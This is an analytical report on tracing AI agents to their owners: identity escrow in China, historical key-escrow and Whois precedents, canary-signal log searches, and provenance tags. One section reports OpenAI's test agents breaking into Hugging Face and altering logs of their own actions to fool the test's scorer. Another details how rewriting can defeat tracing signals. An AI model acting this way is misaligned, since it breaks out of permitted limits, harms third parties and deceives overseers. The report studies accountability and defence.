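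How well a pseudonym protects its holder depends on who can look it up and what they have to show first. An agent known as P19 is close to anonymous if only a judge can order the link to a name disclosed, but hardly anonymous if any registry clerk can look it up. In identity escrow, a third party keeps the link and discloses it only under set conditions. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose could work this way, with a neutral body releasing data only through due process after an agent had caused harm.

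### How China's system binds an agent to a person

In July 2026 Yifan He and three colleagues described the Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for state bodies that take part in it. All four disclose these interests and are candid about the design's weaknesses, but outsiders can't inspect the system, so most of what follows relies on their account.

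The design divides the link between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, knows who a person is but not which agents she has. The State Information Center, an institution attached to the national economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is. Binding an agent works like this:

1. The woman opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
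2. The ministry tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a pairwise pseudonym for her, a reference number such as R52.
3. She installs the Center's software on her own computer or phone. Her agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one with the Center.
4. The Center signs a credential stating that the key belongs to a verified person. The credential contains neither her name nor R52.
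5. CNNIC, China's internet registry, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

She needs only one face scan, however many agents she links. For a company's agent, a state register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to produce a new proof for that request, and the service keeps the proof. Other services can accept agents without a proof.

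The ministry's half is older than the agent system. Its rules, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025 and let people prove who they are online with a string of letters and digits that doesn't show their name.

### How a trace works

Suppose an agent sells a sofa that never arrives. The marketplace gives investigators the proof it kept, which leads to the agent's address. The investigators serve a legal demand on the Center, which returns R52. They serve a second demand on the ministry, which returns the name behind R52.

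| Body | What it holds | What it learns from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | The agent's address and proof | Nothing about the owner |
| State Information Center | R52 and the agent's key and address | That someone wanted this agent's reference |
| Ministry of Public Security | R52 and the owner's name | That someone wanted the name behind R52 |
| Legal authority | Nothing at first | Which person owns the agent |

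Splitting the records this way has advantages over a single database with access rules. A thief who copies only the Center's records of agents, or only the ministry's records of names, can't link an agent to a person. The system also gives the marketplace no verified name that it could sell or leak.

The drawback is that the buyer of the sofa can't find the seller herself and has to get the authorities to act. The authors defend this by arguing that companies that want to exploit people's identities could also use any method that let her find the seller privately.

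The system hides the owner better than it hides the agent. An agent's address is public and stays the same everywhere, so two services can match their records of it. The pairwise pseudonyms in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal are meant to prevent this. If the agent books one household's dentist appointments, those records will soon identify the household. A careful owner could link a separate agent for each purpose, since services can't tell from the credentials that two agents share an owner.

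### Two halves of one state

The split between the two agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. Each agency is supposed to answer only valid legal demands, but no technical control prevents it from answering an improper one. The four authors concede that a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and can do so in bulk if its law allows.

The separation between the two agencies may be weaker in practice than it looks. The police will probably want most of the traces, and the ministry that runs the police already holds the names, so a police investigator needs cooperation from only one body outside the ministry.

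The organisations have also worked together before. *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), a slide deck, describes an earlier identity project that Red Date developed with Anicert, a wholly owned subsidiary of the ministry. It also lists the planning agency that the Center is attached to as one of the bodies that guided the ministry's identity platform. The design depends on these organisations acting independently of one another, though their history doesn't show that anyone shares data improperly.

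Yifan He and colleagues argue that two separate demands at least leave two records. However, each agency logs only its own step, and nobody can currently combine the logs to reconstruct a whole trace. The owner is not notified, and neither agency could notify them, because neither learns that anyone has connected a name to an agent.

The authors see a conflict here, because an auditor who could follow a trace from end to end would hold both halves. A full audit has this problem, but a more limited one could avoid it. If both agencies recorded the number of the legal order, an auditor could compare order numbers and dates without seeing R52, the agent or the name. This would catch look-ups made without an order.

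The other conceded weaknesses are more specific:

- **The Center can profile people.** All of the woman's agents share R52, so the Center can combine them into one profile that is a single demand away from her name. A new reference for each agent would prevent this, but would make it harder to trace or cut off all of them together.
- **Sub-agents share a key.** If an agent creates five helpers that use the same software connection, a signature shows only that one of the six acted. This is enough to find the owner but not to find the fault.
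- **The owner may be a stand-in.** Someone can pass the face scan and then link any number of agents for a person who pays her. A trace would correctly lead to her and miss the fraudster, a problem familiar from real-name laws.
- **The Center can block people.** On a formal request from an authorised government agency, it can cut off agents through R52 without learning whose they are. The authors have not settled which agencies may ask or how the owner could appeal.

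### Did it launch, and is it voluntary?

Yifan He and colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026. It is unclear whether the launch happened. Chinese news outlets reported the launch of several other agent-identity schemes that year, which are easy to mistake for this one.

In April, CNNIC and two companies released a domain-name system for agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026). It may or may not supply the addresses in the two-agency system. In July, 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under new national standards, which are non-mandatory guidance.

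The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, runs a third scheme. It started in Beijing and began trial operation in Xiamen on 18 September, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By 9 October it was accepting applications from companies and universities, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. So China has working agent registries, but their launches don't show that the split between the ministry and the Center is in use.

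Binding was voluntary in July 2026, when no Chinese law required an agent to join the system, and it probably still was in November. 看点时报's *碳硅道统｜智能体身份确权* (2026), a rather promotional commentary, notes that China's agent-identity practices had not yet become a uniform mandatory standard. It also cites a September safety framework that recommends a unique identifier for every agent that runs independently.

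A compulsory security standard for agents offered to the public is also planned. 人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that drafting was approved in July, but doesn't mention identity binding among the standard's requirements.

As with other optional IDs, binding could still become compulsory in practice if most services ask for the credential.

### Three ways to hold the link

Public agencies are only one possible holder. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares them with two others.

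**The user decides.** The European Union's digital identity wallet, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, keeps credentials on a person's phone and lets them choose what to reveal. This approach protects best against a government or company that wants to know too much, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a fraudster will choose to reveal nothing.

The wallet has a technical weakness too. EU law forbids the issuer of a credential from tracking its use without the user's permission, but the current formats carry the same issuer signature every time the user shows a credential. An issuer that saw a shop's records could recognise its own signature and tell whose visit it was. The four authors have an interest in criticising a rival design, but independent cryptographers raised much the same objection in 2024.

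**Public agencies hold the link between an agent's ID and the person behind it.** This option protects people best from shops and platforms, because they never receive the name, but it protects people least from the state. It also lets agencies identify a fraudster without the fraudster's cooperation.

**Several parties must combine their pieces of a key to open a record.** The divided opener's key for group signatures works this way. Suppose any three of five holders can open a record. If each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

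Requiring only three of the five holders also keeps the system usable when some are unavailable. If each holder is unavailable one day in ten, at least three are available on about 99% of days, but all five are available on only 59%.

These figures depend heavily on whether the bodies involved decide independently. If one minister appoints all five key holders and can order them to comply, the chance of abuse could rise back to 10%. Two agencies that decided independently would bring it down to 1%, almost as low as with five key holders. So the number of bodies matters less than whether anyone can give them all the same order. That question is also open for the split authorities in vehicle certificates. Cryptography still helps, because it prevents a single official with access to one database from opening a record by ignoring the rules.

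| Model | Threat it handles best | Threat it handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides | A government or company that asks for too much | A fraudster who refuses to reveal anything |
| Public agencies hold the link | Shops and platforms that profit from identity | The state that controls the agencies |
| Several parties must cooperate | One corrupt insider or overreaching agency | An authority that controls enough of the parties |

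### Does the rule for choosing work?

Yifan He and colleagues propose a rule based on whether the agent's owner has more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the greater threat, public agencies should hold the link between the ID and the owner in escrow. If the state is, the user should decide. Escrow is appropriate only if the agent's actions have legal consequences and courts credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. Where courts don't, the rule is "do not deploy escrow here".

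The rule gives sensible answers in easy cases. An agent that looks up a museum's opening hours does nothing with legal consequences, so nobody needs to hold a link to its owner. If an agent sells sofas to strangers in a country with strong courts, the link to its owner is a good candidate for escrow.

Choosing a design according to whom its users fear works less well for a whole population. A shopkeeper may fear the platforms she sells on, while a journalist in the same city fears the police. A national system gives both the same design, and basing it on the more common fear would expose the people who most need protection from the state.

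The rule also covers only two of the three models compared. Its authors base it on proportionality, a legal test that asks for the least intrusive method that achieves the aim. They concede that the cryptographic model resists abuse better than theirs does, so by their own test, a country that can run that model should prefer it. They didn't use it because they would have had to re-engineer the ministry's identity service. That is understandable for a team working with existing infrastructure, but it doesn't make the public-agency model less intrusive.

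China itself is the hardest case. The paper does not say whether its system meets the condition about courts, which it describes as a legal question beyond its writers' expertise. But Chinese police can generally approve their own searches and technical surveillance without a judge, and the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The condition therefore seems to fail, and the paper's own rule would count against using its system.

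They also predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agent identity will fragment along that line. The evidence from existing practice is mixed. The United States made its first agreements on direct cross-border data requests with Britain and Australia, which fits the prediction. But in 2025 China and the European Union both signed the United Nations cybercrime convention, which commits its parties to help each other collect electronic evidence, though it lets them refuse on certain grounds.

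### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while leaving the police a way in. The government would split each chip's key between two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury, and neither part would reveal anything alone. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts.

Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so critics made the objection that now applies to China's system. The design also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that let the police identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving phone checked that block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts, or 42 minutes on the hardware of the time. The call would then be encrypted, but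 the police could not recover the key. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

The government had always called Clipper voluntary, but documents EPIC obtained in 1995 showed that the FBI and other agencies had concluded, before it was announced, that such a scheme would work only if the law required it in all encryption products. The same pressure could arise with agent IDs. Criminals have the least reason to bind their agents to their identities, so a voluntary system will miss many of the cases that justified it, and officials may then ask for a compulsory one.

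In reports in 1997 and 2015, computer scientists argued against key escrow in general because it creates a valuable target for thieves, makes systems more complicated, and sets a precedent that other governments will follow. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* answers that two half-databases are a less valuable target than one complete database, and that splitting the data between institutions adds less complexity than new cryptography. It does not answer the argument about precedent.

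The reply about theft is good but incomplete, because an attacker who can impersonate someone entitled to ask for the data doesn't have to steal a database. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police, Bloomberg reported the next year. An attacker who sent a convincing forgery to both Chinese agencies would get around the split without breaking into either.

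The Clipper chip is an imperfect precedent for identity escrow. A mistaken disclosure under Clipper would have exposed what people said on the phone, while one under identity escrow would expose only who owns an agent, although that would also link the owner to every record the agent has left.

### Domain names after 2018

Domain names offer evidence about what happens when a public register closes. For decades, anyone could use a service called Whois to look up the name, postal address, email address and phone number of a website's owner. Investigators used it to link scam sites, but spammers and stalkers used it too. Owners who wanted privacy could pay a proxy company to list its details in place of theirs.

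When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, let the companies that sell them (registrars) hide most of the owners' personal details from the public record. A 2021 study by the consultancy Interisle found that the record did not identify 86.5% of owners, including those who used proxy services, up from 24% before the change. Interisle estimated that registrars were hiding perhaps five times as much as the law required. The regulation protects people, not companies, but registrars found it cheaper and safer to hide everything than to work out which owners were people.

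People who want the hidden details now have to ask. The early results depended a great deal on who was counting:

- AppDetex, which pursued fake sites for Facebook, complained in October 2018 that only about 3% of its roughly 9,000 requests had produced a full record.
- Tucows, a large registrar, reported about 2,100 requests in the first nine months and disclosed data in about a quarter of them. It said that most of the others failed because the requester never supplied the missing information.

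Roughly nine in ten of the requests to Tucows came from commercial interests such as trademark owners, and very few came from the police. A look-up system that lawmakers justify by pointing to serious crime may therefore be used mostly for business disputes.

The other complaint is delay. ICANN's current policy gives registrars two business days to acknowledge a request and normally up to 30 days to answer it. When ICANN published the policy in February 2024, it left out a deadline for urgent requests because the parties couldn't agree on one. An EU cybersecurity directive requires an answer within 72 hours. ICANN opened a central request service in November 2023, but registrars could choose whether to take part.

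Even 72 hours is too slow to stop a phishing attack. Adam Oest and colleagues found in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. Thirty days may be enough for a lawsuit, and a website can block an agent by its pseudonym in the meantime.

An agent registry could also avoid the domain system's mistake about companies by recording at registration whether each operator is a business or a private person. It could then publish the details of businesses and hide only those of private people. Recording this at the start would be much easier than sorting millions of old entries afterwards.

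### Safeguards that outsiders can test

Powers to look people up tend to spread to less serious matters. In 2008 Poole Borough Council in England followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It used a surveillance law that the government had defended as a tool against serious crime. A tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful in 2010. Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance and, in most cases, to use it only for more serious offences.

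Yifan He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews and published statistics, but the system does not yet include them. Because a promise of oversight is hard to check, the table states the main safeguards as rules that an auditor, a journalist or an agent's owner could test. The time periods in the table are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Possible rule | Test | China's system, as described in July 2026 |
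|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A published list of the offences and claims that justify a look-up | Does every look-up cite one of them? | No list |
| Court order | A judge approves each look-up of a named agent | Do both agencies refuse when an auditor sends a defective order? | Requires a valid legal demand, but nothing technical enforces this |
| Notice | The owner hears within 90 days, unless a judge postpones it | Did a sample of traced owners get a letter? | None |
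| Logs | Both agencies record the order number, date and official | Does each entry match the court's own register? | Separate logs that nobody can combine |
| Published counts | Yearly totals of requests, refusals and people identified | Do the two agencies' totals agree? | Planned, perhaps only as a range |
| Deletion dates | Services delete proofs after 12 months unless a case is open | Can an auditor still find a 13-month-old proof? | No date given |
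| Penalties | Fines or prosecution for improper look-ups, and compensation for the owner | How many cases led to a penalty? | None described |

Published totals can reveal discrepancies even when the details have to stay secret. Suppose the Center reports that it gave out 400 references in a year, while the ministry reports that it matched 650 of the references it had issued to the Center to names. Someone would have to explain the extra 250. The totals should count people as well as orders, because a single order could cover a thousand agents.

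A low number of traces is harder to interpret. The four authors point out that few traces in the first year could mean that the system deters misuse, or that hardly anyone uses it yet. Similarly, if a court approves every request, the police may have asked only in strong cases, or the judge may not have read the requests. Publishing how many traces led to a charge or a successful claim would help to tell these two explanations apart.

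Of the safeguards, officials are most likely to resist notice, because warning the person could ruin an investigation. American wiretap law delays the notice, normally to no more than 90 days after the tap ends, and a judge can postpone it further. In some emergencies, investigators can also start a tap without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours. Both rules would suit requests to identify the person behind an agent.

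Victims need their own way to find the person behind an agent's ID, since the police won't investigate every undelivered order. American courts already handle similar requests from people who want to sue anonymous internet users. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court said that the person suing must try to notify the anonymous user, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the user's right to speak anonymously. The company in that case failed to show that the posts had harmed it, and it never got the name. A buyer whose sofa never arrived would have a receipt as evidence and should find the test much easier to pass.

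Deletion dates have to leave the buyer enough time to go to court. If she discovers after 11 months that the sofa is a fake, a 12-month limit gives her only a few weeks. Once she complains, the marketplace should therefore keep the relevant proof until the case ends. It can still delete the proofs of every other agent on schedule.

Penalties should cover people who make improper requests as well as officials who grant them. A small fine might not deter an investigator who invents a fraud allegation to find a journalist's source. If courts excluded whatever an improper look-up produced, the investigator would also gain much less from it, at least when they wanted evidence for a trial.

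## Can a harmful agent be traced if it carries no ID?

An agent with no ID can often be traced because it leaves records with the companies whose services it uses. The most useful records are usually the logs of the company that runs the agent's AI model. But an investigator has to work out which company that is and find the right session among thousands. Even then, the trail can end at a stolen account, or it can lead to a model running on a criminal's own computer.

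A fraudster's agent can carry no ID, or somebody else's. A website could turn away every agent without an ID, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Nor would the website's check stop a scam agent that phones pensioners. IDs therefore work best when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake, and tracing other harmful agents requires other evidence.

### What other evidence is there?

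*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Agents use the same accounts, networks and payment systems, which produce much the same records.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account logs | The model's provider | Which account's session read or wrote a certain text, and when | Does not show who was using the account, or everything the agent did elsewhere |
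| Hosting and payment records | Cloud companies, banks and card networks | Which customer rented a server, and how they paid | The card may be stolen |
| Network data | Websites and internet providers | Which address a request came from | The address may belong to a relay |
| Style and behaviour | Anyone who dealt with the agent | That two incidents look alike, or that a certain model was probably involved | Many customers use the same model |

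Investigators usually have to combine records from several organizations. A website gives them an internet address, the address leads to a cloud company, the cloud company names a customer, and the customer's card leads to a bank. Each step may need its own legal request, possibly in a different country. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident and describe the problem as "throughput, not feasibility". Agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them this way.

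### Tracing the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Although OpenAI was not trying to hide, nobody connected the break-in to the company until nine days after it began.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged it. Its staff also used AI to analyse a log of over 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. The agents' behaviour suggested that someone had built them on a tool for security research, but Hugging Face could not tell which model they used, or even whether it was a hosted model or one that anybody could download.

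OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. That date comes from OpenAI's August technical report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the contact on 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and its staff traced this to the hacking test. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Three records then matched:

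- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, because it knew that its attacker had taken them.
- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the account where the agents had stored their files.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated attackers can obtain the same leaked password. All three pieces of evidence together are much harder to explain as coincidence. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

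OpenAI might have found out sooner. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in the test as well, but decided they didn't need to stop it.

### Would an agent ID have helped?

An ID would probably have changed little. OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them an ID for use with outside websites. The agents also worked through other people's accounts and public web services. Even if OpenAI's network had labeled all outgoing traffic, those services might not have passed the label on.

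OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents did, and Hugging Face had detailed records of what had happened to it, but for days nobody compared the two. Telling the agents apart inside OpenAI was a smaller difficulty. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, and that one agent that coordinated others had named itself.

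A quick way to compare Hugging Face's records with those of AI developers would have been more useful than an ID. Hugging Face could have sent the server name and the stolen credentials to every large AI developer on 16 July and asked each to search its records. Developers would have had to include their internal tests in the search, because the attack did not come from a customer's account.

The investigators told Fortune that the agents had also run "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The agents did this mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, but edited logs can mislead an investigator too. A log is much better evidence if the agent can't write to it and someone else's records agree with it. Outsiders can sometimes provide those records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, reconstructs many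 of the agents' actions from public information, although by then people already knew whose agents they were.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

The two companies made the connection because both happened to hold the same unusual strings of characters. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match on purpose, using a distinctive signal they call a canary. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary in something the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the canary ends up in the provider's logs next to an account.

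Suppose an agent is courting a widower over a chat app to steal his savings. He reports it and lets the police write his replies.

1. The police include a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in a reply.
2. The agent sends the reply to its model to work out what to say next. The provider's log records the text, the time and the account.
3. The police note that the agent answered at 14:02. They ask each provider to search its logs from 14:00 to 14:04 for the code.
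4. The provider that finds the code can warn or suspend the account itself, or give the details to the police through the proper legal process.

The police don't need to know in advance which provider the agent uses, and the other providers find nothing. If nobody can contact the agent directly, the police have to guess where it will go next, plant the signal there, and record when the agent reads it. A wrong guess wastes the effort but doesn't incriminate anybody.

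Sometimes nobody needs to plant a signal. Chocron and colleagues count any long enough text as a signal if only one session in the time window contains it. The widower's own messages from last Tuesday might work, if he kept them and the provider kept its logs.

### Signals that survive rewriting

An exact code is easy to lose. A phone agent may mishear the code when turning speech into text, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page. An operator who expects such codes can also have other software reword all input before it reaches the model.

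For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the layout of a web page. Each signal is common, so the police plant several at once. The chat tests used a list of 30 writing patterns. If the police secretly draw five at random, there are 142,506 possible combinations. The provider's software scores every session in the time window and reports those with, say, at least three of the five.

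Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Chat.** They generated 200,000 artificial conversations of 12 turns each, and used about 180,000 of them to count false matches.
- **Web pages.** They planted signals in pages from a public archive of the web, and used about 200,000 untouched pages for comparison.
- **Hacking exercises.** They built an agent to solve 15 security puzzles on isolated servers, and used 150 unmarked sessions for comparison.

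Exact codes worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't trying to avoid them. In the chats and the puzzles, the search found every code that reached the model. On web pages, the best-placed codes reached the model more than 60% of the time even when another AI model had extracted the text first.

The table gives results for five planted signals of the subtler kind. "Reworded" means software paraphrased everything the agent read, and "targeted" means the software had the full list of possible signals and tried to change any it found.

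| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Found | Found if reworded | Found if targeted | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The search covers everyone who was active at the time, so if a provider had 100,000 conversations in those four minutes, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 1,500 innocent ones. With nine planted signals and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or 200 innocent conversations, but the search finds only 79% of the marked ones.

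The police could repeat the test a day later with different signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, they could expect less than one wrong account to remain (0.2% of 0.2% of 100,000), and the right account would have about a 62% chance of matching both times. But the errors would not be fully independent, because a company whose agent deals with angry customers all day would keep matching whenever "the caller is angry" was one of the signals.

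Chocron and colleagues rightly describe the output as a ranked list for staff to review. A match on style is a reason to look more closely at an account, but it is not strong enough evidence to suspend the account automatically, let alone to charge anyone.

The success rates in the web and hacking tests may be inflated, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the software more text to search for signals. The hacking test had 150 comparison sessions, so a single false match moves its figure by 0.7 percentage points. The chats were artificial, and real customers' conversations are probably messier.

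### What avoiding the search costs

Targeted rewriting makes an operator's agent less effective, because the signals are part of what the agent needs to understand. In a chat test with nine signals, the rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages. A scam agent that loses track of names and amounts will be less convincing. In the hacking exercises, the agent normally solved 46% of the puzzles. It solved 39% with six signals planted, and 17% with both the signals and targeted rewriting.

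An operator could instead have the agent ignore anything that might contain enough signals to match. This would defeat the search, but under the strict chat threshold the agent would also have to ignore 84% of ordinary conversations.

Even so, the method was weakest in chat, where scams happen. A short conversation may contain each signal only once, so the rewriting software has less to change than on a web page, which repeats its subject in headings, menus and text. With nine signals, the search still found 84.7% of the conversations after targeted rewriting. But the search found every conversation when nobody interfered, so this test apparently used a looser threshold than the strict one above and would flag more innocent people.

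### How much work is a search?

Search time depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the provider's whole archive. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact codes in up to 13,000 documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens, the units a model processes, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter.

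Style signals take more computing because a small AI model has to read every session. If 500,000 sessions were active and each took a hundredth of a second to read, one machine would need about 83 minutes, and 100 machines would need less than a minute. A large provider can afford that for a serious case, and would probably spend more on paying people to review hundreds of false matches.

### Where the trail ends

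The method needs the provider's help and a log to search. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider that records each input with its time and account. Some providers have offered not to store business customers' conversations, and a search can't find the agents of customers who accepted. An order to preserve records can't recover what the provider has already deleted. Several US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face break-in, but they already knew which company to ask.

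Agents that run on openly available models are harder to trace. If the operator rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have logs. If the operator runs it on a private computer, nobody else sees the conversation, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. They argue that even criminals tend to use hosted models because these are the most capable. For example, a group that Anthropic suspects of working for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against several Mexican government bodies.

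Those examples may make hosted models look more common in crime than they are. Anthropic reported the first case itself, but no provider monitors a model that a criminal runs on a private computer. Open models can also handle serious security work. Hugging Face used one on its own computers to analyse the break-in after the safety filters on hosted models blocked the attack commands it needed to examine. A criminal could also switch to an open model if a hosted one refused a request.

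An operator can also buy access to a hosted model from someone who resells it. The provider's log then shows the reseller's account. If 500 people share that account, a search of the log can identify the session that scammed the widower, but not which of the 500 ran it. An illegal reseller has little reason to keep records of its customers. If the operator uses a stolen account, the log leads to the person it was stolen from. The provider can still close either kind of account, which stops the agent for a while.

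Tracing an account can also lead investigators to someone who meant no harm. If a malicious web page hijacked the agent, investigators can correctly identify the agent's operator from the log but still have to find whoever wrote the page. The log may help with that too, because it should contain the text the agent read just before its behavior changed.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because the agent may use an open model, its provider may have refused to take part or deleted the log, or the software may have failed to detect the signals.

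### Is searching logs less intrusive than universal IDs?

Searching logs on demand has a privacy advantage over making every agent carry an ID. The woman who booked the Chicago hotel would give websites no new identifier to match, and nobody would need to run a registry. The search takes place inside the provider, and Chocron and colleagues want the provider to return only the matches, accept requests only from authorised parties and keep a record of each request for auditors.

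But the method works only if providers store people's conversations under their accounts and someone has the power to search them. Those conversations can reveal illnesses, debts and legal trouble, which a random ID would not. Providers already keep many of these logs for their own purposes, so a search may not add to what they store. But if governments came to rely on these searches, they would have a reason to require longer storage and to ban agreements under which providers store nothing.

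Each search also covers people nobody suspects. American police have already made similar requests to Google. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, they used a warrant to have the company search its records for anyone who had looked up the house's address in the preceding days, which led them to the suspects. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it declined to approve such warrants in general.

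Exact codes raise this problem much less than style signals do. Hardly anybody except the target will have a session containing RMA-7T4Q19, unless the police planted it on a public page that other people's agents also read. A search for style requires judging the content of everyone's conversations, and staff may then read some innocent ones to rule them out. The same software could be used to look for people planning a protest or asking about an abortion. A provider that receives a list of five traits can't easily tell whether the police planted them or are describing the people they want to find.

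As with identity escrow, the choice between log searches and pairwise pseudonyms depends on whom a person has more reason to fear. Log searches suit someone who worries about shops and websites. A pairwise pseudonym could be better for someone who worries about the provider or the state, because tracing it requires a record of whose it is, but no stored conversation. This protects the person only partly, since an investigator who wants to know what went wrong will often ask for the conversation anyway.

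IDs and log searches can also be used together, with IDs for large payments and log searches for agents that evade them. In that case, the police should have to use an exact code wherever one would work, and file any signal with a court before the agent reads it. The court could then check that the provider searched for something the police had planted, not a subject people were already discussing.

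## Do provenance tags on AI output identify the people who made it?

Provenance tags on AI output usually identify the software that made it, but not the person who asked for it. A tag with a unique number can still lead to that person if the AI company has recorded which account the number belongs to. The dots that colour laser printers add to pages and a hidden number in Microsoft Office files are older tags that worked in much the same way. Few users knew about either.

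Suppose the Chicago hotel finds a photo of bedbugs in an online review and suspects that somebody's agent generated it. A tag on the photo could make any of three claims:

- **An AI made it.** The hotel can ask the review site to take it down.
- **A certain system made it**, such as "ImageBot, version 4". The hotel knows which company to contact.
- **A certain account asked for it.** Whoever can look up the account can find out whom to blame.

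Only the account number tracks a person by itself, since millions of people may use ImageBot. But the system's name can also lead to a person if the tag includes a time and the company keeps logs. If ImageBot makes 10 million images a day, it averages about 116 a second, so the logs would narrow the search to about 116 requests. A service that makes 5,000 images a day averages one every 17 seconds, so the same timestamp would usually point to a single account.

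### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Under the specification published by C2PA (2026), tagging a file works like this:

1. The camera or program that makes the file writes a set of statements about it, called assertions. These might include the fact that an AI generated the image, or a camera's model and GPS location.
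2. It calculates a hash of the content, so that anyone can detect a later change.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a cryptographic key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. It normally stores all this in the file as a "manifest", which has its own random identifier.

Anyone with the right software can read the manifest. As with agent IDs, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the information is true. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

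The signer named in a provenance tag is normally a product. But if each phone had its own certificate, people could still be tracked, because all the photos from one phone would carry the same certificate. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for every photo.

Metadata survives ordinary copying, and editing programs that support the C2PA standard add a new manifest to the old one. A screenshot loses the metadata, and many websites delete it from uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real.

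### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. One common method for text works on the model's choice of tokens:

1. For each new token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the model's vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red".
2. The model slightly favours green tokens.
3. Someone with the key counts the green tokens in a suspect text.

About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green, so a 200-token passage should have about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of getting 130 or more by chance is less than one in 50,000. A count that high is good evidence that the model wrote the text, but the watermark contains no information about the user.

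A watermark can also carry a message. For each token, the key determines which bit of the message to encode, and the model favours green tokens if that bit is 0 and red tokens if it is 1. The detector then recovers each bit by checking whether its tokens are mostly green or mostly red. If a 200-token text carries 32 bits, each bit is encoded in only about six tokens, so changing a few words can flip it.

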